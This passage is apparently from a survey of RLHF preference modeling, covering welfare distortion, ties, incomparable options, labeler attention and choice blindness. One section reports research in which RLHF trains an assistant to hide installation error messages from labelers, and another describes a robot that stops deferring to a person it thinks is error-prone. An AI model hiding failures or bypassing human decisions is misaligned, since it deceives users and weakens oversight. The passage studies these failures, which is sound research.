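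Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread can indicate hidden context. They tested this on Anthropic's HH data, where some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected answers on which the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide spread also made the model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. But the distributions still come from comparisons, so they cannot distinguish a minority whose gap is 8 from one whose gap is 80.

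### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst possible loss. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model with reliability $\beta$. A training method's distortion is

$$\sup\ \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

where $W$ is social welfare and the maximum covers every policy within a fixed limit on drift from the reference model. The supremum covers all populations, reference models and limits, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the attainable welfare.

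Besides RLHF and direct preference optimization, they study Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a reward to each answer. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the drift limit. Without a limit, this is the maximal lottery described earlier. The results depend on the quantity

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

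| Method | Distortion without a drift limit | Distortion with a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | more than $D$, at most $D^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

If a person has a 1% chance of choosing their least favorite possible answer over their favorite, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least 43% of the best possible welfare, while RLHF without a drift limit is guaranteed only 18%.

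No method can beat $D$ because, in some populations, pairwise comparisons give no sign of which answer is best. Suppose $\beta = 4.6$ and 2.3% of people give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, although the special answer has 2.34 times the average utility of any other. With many answers, a method can hardly do better than guess. If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might find the best answer from patterns in individual people's choices, but Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning still cannot beat $D$.

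The exponential loss under RLHF arises when most comparisons involve an answer that the policy can rarely produce. In one example, most people love answer C, like A a little and get nothing from B. A tiny minority loves B and gets nothing from the other two. Labelers mostly compare A and B with C, and the minority makes B beat C slightly more often than A does, so the fit ranks B above A. But the reference model almost never produces C and the drift limit keeps it rare, which leaves A and B, and the trained policy produces B. It is still an open question how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference model.

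Nash learning limits the loss but does not recover the missing information. In the 60/40 example it also chooses A, because A wins more comparisons. With the gaps divided by 8 and each person's worse answer given a utility of 0, A's welfare is 0.15 and B's is 0.40. Choosing A therefore loses a factor of 2.7 in welfare, within the guaranteed maximum of 4.0 for $\beta = 8$.

### Counting wins instead of matching percentages

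Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how the standard fit weights different people. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fit then points in the direction of an average of everyone's feature weights, in which person $i$ counts in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[\sigma(g_i)\,(1-\sigma(g_i))\big],$$

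where $g_i$ is that person's utility gap for a pair. The quantity in brackets is the variance of the person's choice. It is about 0.1 for a gap of 2 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8, so people with strong preferences count least.

The proposed repair, the sign estimator, changes only the loss function. The standard loss fits the reward to the percentage of people who prefer each answer, while the sign estimator minimizes the number of comparisons ranked the wrong way. When the reward is built from shared features, matching the percentages can skew the whole reward function, even if the majority is right about every pair.

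This works if the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues prove that it does when people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal one in the other. If two answers have the same average utility, symmetry splits the choices evenly, and raising one answer's average utility gives it the majority. For example, if half of people prefer A by 2 and half prefer B by 6, B is better by 2 on average and wins 56% of comparisons.

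The 60/40 example violates the assumption. Relative to the average, which favors B by 2, 60% of people deviate by 4 towards A and 40% by 6 towards B. The sign estimator would therefore choose A too. It recovers the order of the average utilities, or the direction of the average feature weights, but not the size of the gaps. Its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

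Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person and generated comparisons from these functions. The standard fit's estimate of the average feature weights was 63° from the true average, and the method reduced this angle to 41°. The standard fit disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the method on about 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violations. However, 41° is still a large error, and the researchers did not use human labels or train a policy.

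### Comparing strength between people

All these welfare calculations treat one person's gap of 8 as larger than another's gap of 2. Nobody can directly observe whether it is larger, and people can exaggerate how much they care.

Whitfill and Slocum use money as a common scale, although a dollar may mean less to a rich labeler than to a poor one. They also divide each labeler's stated payments by that labeler's standard deviation. If the 40% in the example had gaps four times as large as everyone else's on every prompt, this adjustment would erase the difference and A would win. If their gaps were larger on only one prompt in many, most of the difference on that prompt would remain. The adjustment is easier to defend when labelers are estimating a single developer's preferences, because differences in scale then reflect only how people use numbers.

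The numbers are also noisy. When several labelers judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum answer that using payments still identified the preferred model more often in their first experiment.

Ignoring strength of preference still involves comparing people, because the standard fit gives the least weight to those with the firmest preferences. A developer may have good reasons to give everyone an equal vote, but the result may not maximize average utility. Other goals also require information about strength. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid large losses for some people would choose the first.

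Researchers can learn something about strength of preference without asking people for numbers. Halpern and colleagues report that the time a labeler takes to answer can indicate strength, and that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the distribution of preferences under certain conditions. Suppose a group is either indifferent between two options or evenly split between strong opposing views. One comparison per person gives a 50–50 result in both cases. If each person judges the pair twice, with independent errors, the two answers match half the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

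Exaggeration is harder to prevent. Labelers can inflate hypothetical payments without losing any money, and Whitfill and Slocum's labelers, unlike many users, had no evident stake in the resulting model. Whitfill and Slocum suggest a fixed budget for all prompts as future work. This would help because overstating one improvement would leave less to spend on the others. Ordinary comparisons also limit the damage, because a labeler gets only one vote on a pair, however strongly they claim to feel. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give people reasons to misreport.

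## Ties, abstentions and options that cannot be ranked

Asking a labeler how much better one answer is still assumes that they find one better. Sometimes the two are equally good, or the labeler doesn't know which is better, for example because they can't check which of two medication doses is correct. Sometimes the labeler understands both answers but neither prefers one nor considers them equal. Economists call such options incomparable.

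Suppose a user asks about a frightening diagnosis. Answer A is detailed and blunt, while answer B is tactful and vague. A labeler may understand exactly what each answer offers and still be unable to say whether the detail or the tact matters more, or whether they matter equally.

### Why incomparability is not a tie

If the labeler has to choose, they flip a coin, and A wins half the time. Now let A⁺ be the same answer as A with one garbled sentence fixed. The labeler prefers A⁺ to A 95% of the time. But fixing a sentence doesn't settle whether detail matters more than tact, so the labeler also flips a coin between A⁺ and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these choices require

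$$r(A) = r(B), \qquad r(B) = r(A^+), \qquad r(A^+) - r(A) = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9.$$

The first two equations imply that the last gap is zero, so no single score per answer fits all three facts. Changing the formula doesn't help if the new one still assumes that people choose 50/50 only between answers with equal scores.

If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit puts A⁺ about 0.66 above B and B about 0.66 above A. If the reference model produces all three equally often and $\tau$ is 0.5, the trained policy produces A⁺ almost four times as often as B, although the labeler was undecided between them.

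A small improvement to one option can distinguish a tie from incomparability, because if A and B were tied, a slightly improved version of A would beat B as reliably as it beats A. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) that uses this idea. People could commit at once to a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved sum of money, or wait a week and then choose between the original versions. Danan and Ziegelmeyer treated the lottery and the money as incomparable for anyone who preferred waiting to both improved offers.

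The test is less useful for detecting ignorance, because a labeler who doesn't know which dose is correct may also refuse to let a fixed sentence decide. The developer would have to ask whether more information would settle the choice.

### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can describe the labeler's choices where a single one cannot. The labeler prefers one option to another only when all the functions agree. For the example, two are enough:

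| Answer | Utility if detail matters most | Utility if tact matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| A⁺ | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 8 |

Both functions rank A⁺ above A, so the labeler prefers A⁺. The functions disagree about how B compares with A and with A⁺, so the labeler has no preference between B and either of them.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, build a learning method on this idea. The labeler can call the first option better, worse, equally good or incomparable. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the options under utility function $i$, and $\bar\delta$ is the average of these differences, each label has a score:

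$$h_{\text{better}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{worse}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = a, \quad h_{\text{incomparable}} = b + c\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}.$$

The chance of each label is proportional to $e^h$, where $h$ is the label's score. The score for "incomparable" rises when the utility functions disagree. With $a = 0.5$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0.5$, the labeler calls A⁺ better than A 77% of the time, A and B incomparable 97% of the time, and A⁺ and B incomparable 92% of the time.

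The extra flexibility makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more utility functions, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. With two functions and enough varied data, the labels determine the functions except for which is which and how large their disagreements are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of functions can fit the labels equally well, although the data still determine differences in their sum. The engineer must also specify the number of functions in advance. Drago and colleagues illustrate the method in a grid world, without human labels.

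The method can find policies that do well under different weightings of detail and tact, but a chatbot has to give one answer, so someone still has to choose among the policies.

### What a forced choice records

If labelers must pick a winner, a tie is recorded as a win for one answer. These wins balance out over many labels on the same pair, but most datasets have only one label per pair. A labeler who doesn't know which answer is right may judge by length or a confident tone, and collecting more labels from similar people would repeat the error. When answers can't be ranked, a labeler may choose at random and produce the contradiction above, or adopt a rule such as "take the more detailed one", which looks like a firm preference for detail in the data.

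Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate these effects for ratings such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Let $\theta$ be the shares of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept only "yes", only "no" or both. The matrix $E$ describes lapses of attention, and $F$ describes how raters who accept both answers pick one when they have to. The forced ratings then have the distribution

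$$O = F\,E\,\theta.$$

Suppose 30% of raters find a comment clearly toxic, 10% find it clearly harmless and 60% consider either answer reasonable. If the last group answers "toxic" 20% of the time, 42% of all ratings are "toxic" and the majority label is "not toxic". If they answer "toxic" 80% of the time, the share rises to 78% and the label reverses, although no rater's view of the comment has changed. The forced ratings alone do not reveal $F$.

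When developers choose a language model to replace human raters, a model that shares the raters' views may appear to disagree with them because it resolves doubtful cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on toxicity ratings. The model chosen using standard validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish forced choice from a format that records indecision directly by having raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

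### What happens when people may defer

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. In two laboratory experiments, participants saw every possible set of two or more headsets from a range of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every set, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now".

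At the end, the researchers drew one set at random for each participant, who made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset. Deferring cost these winners £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second, and changing an earlier choice cost them £4 or £6. Participants in the first experiment could try the headsets before the final choice. Those in the second received no new information, so deferring only delayed their choice.

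About a third of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and those who did deferred on almost half of the sets. The researchers then counted the participants whose actual choices never contradicted each other.

| Participants | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% of 128 | 71% of 154 |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

A questionnaire at the end of each session measured decisiveness. The results suggest that forced choice mainly reduces consistency among people who find decisions hard. The overall difference is statistically significant in the pooled data but not in either experiment alone.

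People who make fewer choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, which was almost zero in the forced group and about 10% in the group that could abstain. This reduced the difference between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4. A third experiment, which offered only pairs of money lotteries, found no significant overall difference between the groups. Since RLHF mostly uses pairs, that result is a reason not to expect a "can't decide" button to make answers much more consistent.

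The researchers also compared two models of people's choices and deferrals. In the standard model, a person has a complete ranking of the options and always chooses. In the model with incomplete preferences, a person chooses if one option beats all the others on offer and defers if none does. The second model fitted better for 81% of the 54 people who deferred, and perfectly for 30%. The comparison somewhat favored the second model, because the standard model counts every deferral as an error. The researchers say that people behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, but don't claim that the experiment proves they were.

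### Models that allow ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, apply two of these extensions to language models. Write $d$ for A's reward minus B's. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge cannot detect a difference below some threshold $\kappa$, which gives

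$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\kappa), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\kappa),$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. Davidson (1970) kept the odds of a win against a loss at $e^d$, as in Bradley-Terry, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of winning and losing:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}.$$

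Chen and colleagues set $\kappa = \ln 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good answers tie half the time. The table gives the chances of A winning, a tie, and B winning.

| Reward gap $d$ | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, –, 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 88%, –, 12% | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 98%, –, 2% | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

In direct preference optimization, $d$ depends on how much the policy has raised each answer's probability relative to the reference model. Training on a win increases $d$, while training on a tie moves it towards zero. Standard practice is to discard near-ties. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar answers.

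To test the alternative, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate. For each sentence, the model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. In a similar experiment, they trained a smaller model to summarize posts.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made performance worse. Adding them with either tie model matched the performance of training on the clear pairs alone and kept the policy closer to the reference model. The tie models also gave more sensible rewards on new translations. After ordinary training on clear pairs, the reward gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations. Rao-Kupper training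 with ties reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It also raised the share of tied pairs that a Rao-Kupper rule identified correctly from 33% to 72%, but the rule's accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

No person declared any of these ties, and the tests contained no incomparable pairs. Recording incomparable pairs as ties would bring back the earlier contradiction, because the model would pull A towards B and B towards A⁺ while pushing A⁺ above A. Drago and colleagues' model avoids this by treating "tie" and "incomparable" as separate labels. With a single utility function and no "incomparable" label, it reduces to Davidson's model.

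### The safety argument and its costs

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forcing people to choose can weaken an AI system's reason to accept human control. In the paper's game, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide whether it may act. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices. If the person is fully rational, deferring is never worse than the other two options, because the person will block only harmful actions. If the person often makes mistakes, the robot may do better by acting alone.

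For example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 8 on average, while deferring to someone who never errs is worth 9. If the robot believes the person makes the wrong decision 25% of the time, deferring is worth only 6.5, so the robot acts.

Coin flips between incomparable options can create that belief. If half of a person's past choices were coin flips and the robot assumes that one option was always better, it will infer a 25% error rate even if every other choice was correct. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of the person must allow for incomplete preferences. They also prove that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

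The strength of the argument depends on how the robot interprets coin flips. A Bradley-Terry learner would take a 50–50 split to mean that two options are equally good, not that the person is unreliable. But in the A, B and A⁺ example, its fitted rewards would still imply that the labeler picks A over A⁺ 21% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

Letting people abstain has its own drawbacks. If labelers abstain on a quarter of pairs and developers discard those pairs, standard errors grow by about 15%. The loss of precision is smaller if labelers would have answered those pairs at random. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models as judges, finds that the comparisons that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering people's ranking. But discarding pairs can also leave answers with no chain of comparisons linking them, as would happen with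 B and the two versions of A.

A labeler can also abstain to avoid reading. Costa-Gomes and colleagues discouraged needless deferral by charging for it, but still excluded 58 people who deferred when only one headset was offered. Even a sincere abstention is ambiguous. Drago and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people deferred more when options conflicted or were similarly attractive. Developers would learn more from separate buttons for "equally good", "I can't judge this" and "no preference" than from a single button, if labelers used them carefully.

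### Language models as judges

When a language model replaces the labeler, the format of the question largely determines how many ties it gives. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave equal scores in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. Most of these ties arose because the judge used only about 20 different scores. Having the judge compare the same answers directly cut ties to 3.9% and raised its effective rate of picking the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%. Forcing a choice can therefore recover information when one answer is better.

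It does not help when no answer follows from what the judge knows. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can recognize that preferences leave a question open. It gave four models people's stated preferences and asked questions about them, some of which had no determinate answer. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the openly available OSS-120B, none of them its maker's newest. A judge of chatbot answers would also have to work out the preferences, which this test supplied.

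If someone ranks four items in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have *a* and *d* together or *b* and *c* together. On almost every question of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. Their answers rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. The accuracy gap between answerable and unanswerable questions stayed essentially the same when answers that did mention it were counted as correct.

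The models made different errors on partial rankings, where *a* is preferred to *c* if a chain of stated preferences connects them. Claude and Gemini often named a winner when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable when a chain did exist. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognize unanswerable questions, but it led Claude to choose that option when the answer followed from the data. A developer who gives a model judge the option to abstain therefore needs to test the judge on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

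## Honest judgments that are mistaken

A labeler can sincerely report a clear preference and still be wrong about which answer is better. Labelers share many of these mistakes because they miss the same hidden facts or have the same weakness for agreeable answers. The Bradley-Terry model allows for random errors but not for these shared ones, and collecting more labels does not average them out.

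### Judging an outcome from part of the evidence

When ChatGPT searches the web, the user who rates its answer doesn't see the pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such ratings. In their model, a labeler sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, instead of the full course of events $s$. The labeler forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened and compares observations by the return, or total reward, they expect:

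$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}[G(s)]\big)\Big),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true return. A standard learner assumes that the labeler saw everything. It therefore infers a different function, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, which measures how good $s$ looks to the labeler.

In one published example, an AI assistant must install CUDA, a software package, and can hide any error messages. Suppose the installation works half of the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with an error message −4, and a failure with the message hidden −6, because the user then doesn't know what to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A labeler who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values an empty log at $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$.

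| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return as it looks to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. The labeler would have to believe the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds for RLHF to teach the assistant to show them instead.

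Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The overestimation error of an outcome is $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and also looks better to the labeler. Here the average error is 2.4, compared with zero for the honest policy. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything.

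Labelers can also be too suspicious. Suppose the assistant installs NumPy. The log is normally silent when the installation works, but the assistant can print a long log instead. A working installation is worth 10, and the long log subtracts 2 because it wastes the user's time. If the labeler thinks silence means success only half of the time, silence looks worth 5 and the long log 8. RLHF then teaches the assistant to print the log, although silence is better. This is called overjustification, in which the policy reduces the labeler's underestimation error ($G - G_{\text{obs}}$ when positive) but achieves a lower true return than the best policy.

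Suppose RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not among those that RLHF ranks highest. Lang and colleagues prove that the RLHF policy must then show at least one of the two failures, provided each state always produces the same observation. The reason is that, for any policy,

$$\text{apparent return} - \text{true return} = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}.$$

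The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so the gap between its apparent and true returns is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so either overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification.

### When modeling the labeler's beliefs helps

If the learner knows what labelers believe, it can look for a return function that explains their choices without assuming that they saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the return up to a constant and any function $G'$ that satisfies

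$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G'(s)] = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o.$$

$G'$ must also be a possible return, meaning a sum of rewards for the states visited. The learner recovers the true return, apart from the constant, exactly when zero is the only such $G'$.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the labels determine only the average value of the two cases. If the labeler believes that one success in ten came from an assistant set to hide errors, a value of 10 for both cases fits the labels exactly as well as 0 for a success without error hiding and 100 for a success with it. A learner that chose the second pair of values would train the assistant to hide errors, even though it had modeled the labeler perfectly.

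In the NumPy example, the labels identify the return. The labeler's beliefs leave one degree of freedom undetermined, but no assignment of rewards to individual states could change the return along it.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated labelers whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four cases they report, while the learner that modeled the labelers' beliefs found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the result to luck.

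When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. But a developer would still need a good model of what each labeler believes about everything they can't see, and beliefs differ between people. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only what people expect about features that affect the reward. They also suggest collecting some expensive judgments based on the full record, or letting labelers question the AI system about what it did.

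### Differences that labelers do not notice

Sometimes all the evidence is on the screen and the labeler misses the part that matters. The peanut shopper overlooked a whole packet, whereas this labeler reads both answers and overlooks a difference between them, such as a subtle error in a fluent paragraph. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing the first answer as

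$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the labeler would see after careful thought. $\beta$ measures how much of that difference they notice, and here it varies from pair to pair. $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as choosing the answer that comes first or has the more familiar format. The formula draws on an economic theory in which people decide how much attention a choice is worth.

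Suppose labelers choose A over B 60% of the time, so $\ell$ is about 0.4. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly equal | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better, but labelers habitually choose answers like A | −2 | 1 | 2.4 |

A Bradley-Terry fit always returns the first. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice frequencies exactly. A larger network or more labels of the same kind therefore cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults without further assumptions.

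If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fit rescales the rewards but keeps their order. Uneven attention can reverse the order even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With attention levels of 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. Because labelers prefer B to C so often, the best fit puts B about 0.12 above A. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, the trained policy produces B more than three times as often as A.

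Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose a developer knows that one of two answers is better by exactly 1 and wants to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, the developer needs at least 4 labels when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 320 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Having labelers read more carefully can therefore help more than hiring many more people who skim.

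Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds of winning would add up to zero around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can explain made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only sampling noise broke the pattern. Sampling noise alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

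The misfit is small, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence. The votes also come from many people and prompts, and disagreement between voters can produce the same loops, as it did with the descriptions of Paris. The result is evidence against a single score for each model, but Xing acknowledges that something other than attention could be the cause.

A second study used existing data from 25 people who made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. Sensitivity to this gap varied sixfold between people. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars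 were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Xing recommends that annotation platforms record response times to help distinguish close pairs from pairs with a hidden difference. The bar task supports only part of that proposal. It shows that people decide faster when they see a large gap, but it included no large gaps that they missed. A labeler who misses a factual error might take as long over that pair as over a real tie.

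### When there is no settled preference to report

In Xing's model, a careful labeler would arrive at a definite view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labelers often have none. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Such a response is called a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It may reflect something the person cares about, but the answer could change with the question's wording.

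Two public datasets in which people rate text on a scale from 0 to 100 contain inconsistent ratings. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was. Among 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

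The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Of the remaining five, four appeared to be errors in doing the task and one was a real but unsettled view. One person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

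These figures don't mean that most labels are non-attitudes, because the 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent. The data are also numerical ratings rather than comparisons, and a person who scores two replies 60 and 40 today and 80 and 60 tomorrow still prefers the first.

However, inconsistency did not average out across people. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labelers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be an artifact, since someone who rates every prompt near 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether removing inconsistent labelers produces a better reward model. They doubt that carelessness explains the pattern, because it persisted among people who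 passed attention checks, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it well.

### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether labelers notice when their choices are reversed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with the response they had supposedly selected and were asked to justify it. For four of these choices per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

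Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had preferred an explanation that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. But when shown the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people similarly missed 87% of swaps.

The experiment is better evidence against using written justifications to check labels than it is of errors in the labels themselves. Participants' justifications for swapped responses were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because the system recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary RLHF involves no swaps. Participants could no longer see both responses when they wrote their reasons, so they may have forgotten which of two similar texts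 they chose, even if they had a reason for choosing it. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, and some participants who didn't object gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences. Disagreement between people could explain part of this result, so a better test of stability would be to show the same person the same pair again.

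To see how unstable labels affect training, Wu trained reward models on HH data after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16% of them halved the average reward gap between better and worse responses for a small model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers who watch only accuracy could miss a large drop in the reward gap. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses worked no better than picking one at random, although its scores kept rising with the number of responses. That failure would be easy to detect, because accuracy had also fallen to chance.

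The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Unstable human judgments probably fall mainly on close pairs, so tests that use random errors may understate the damage from human ones.

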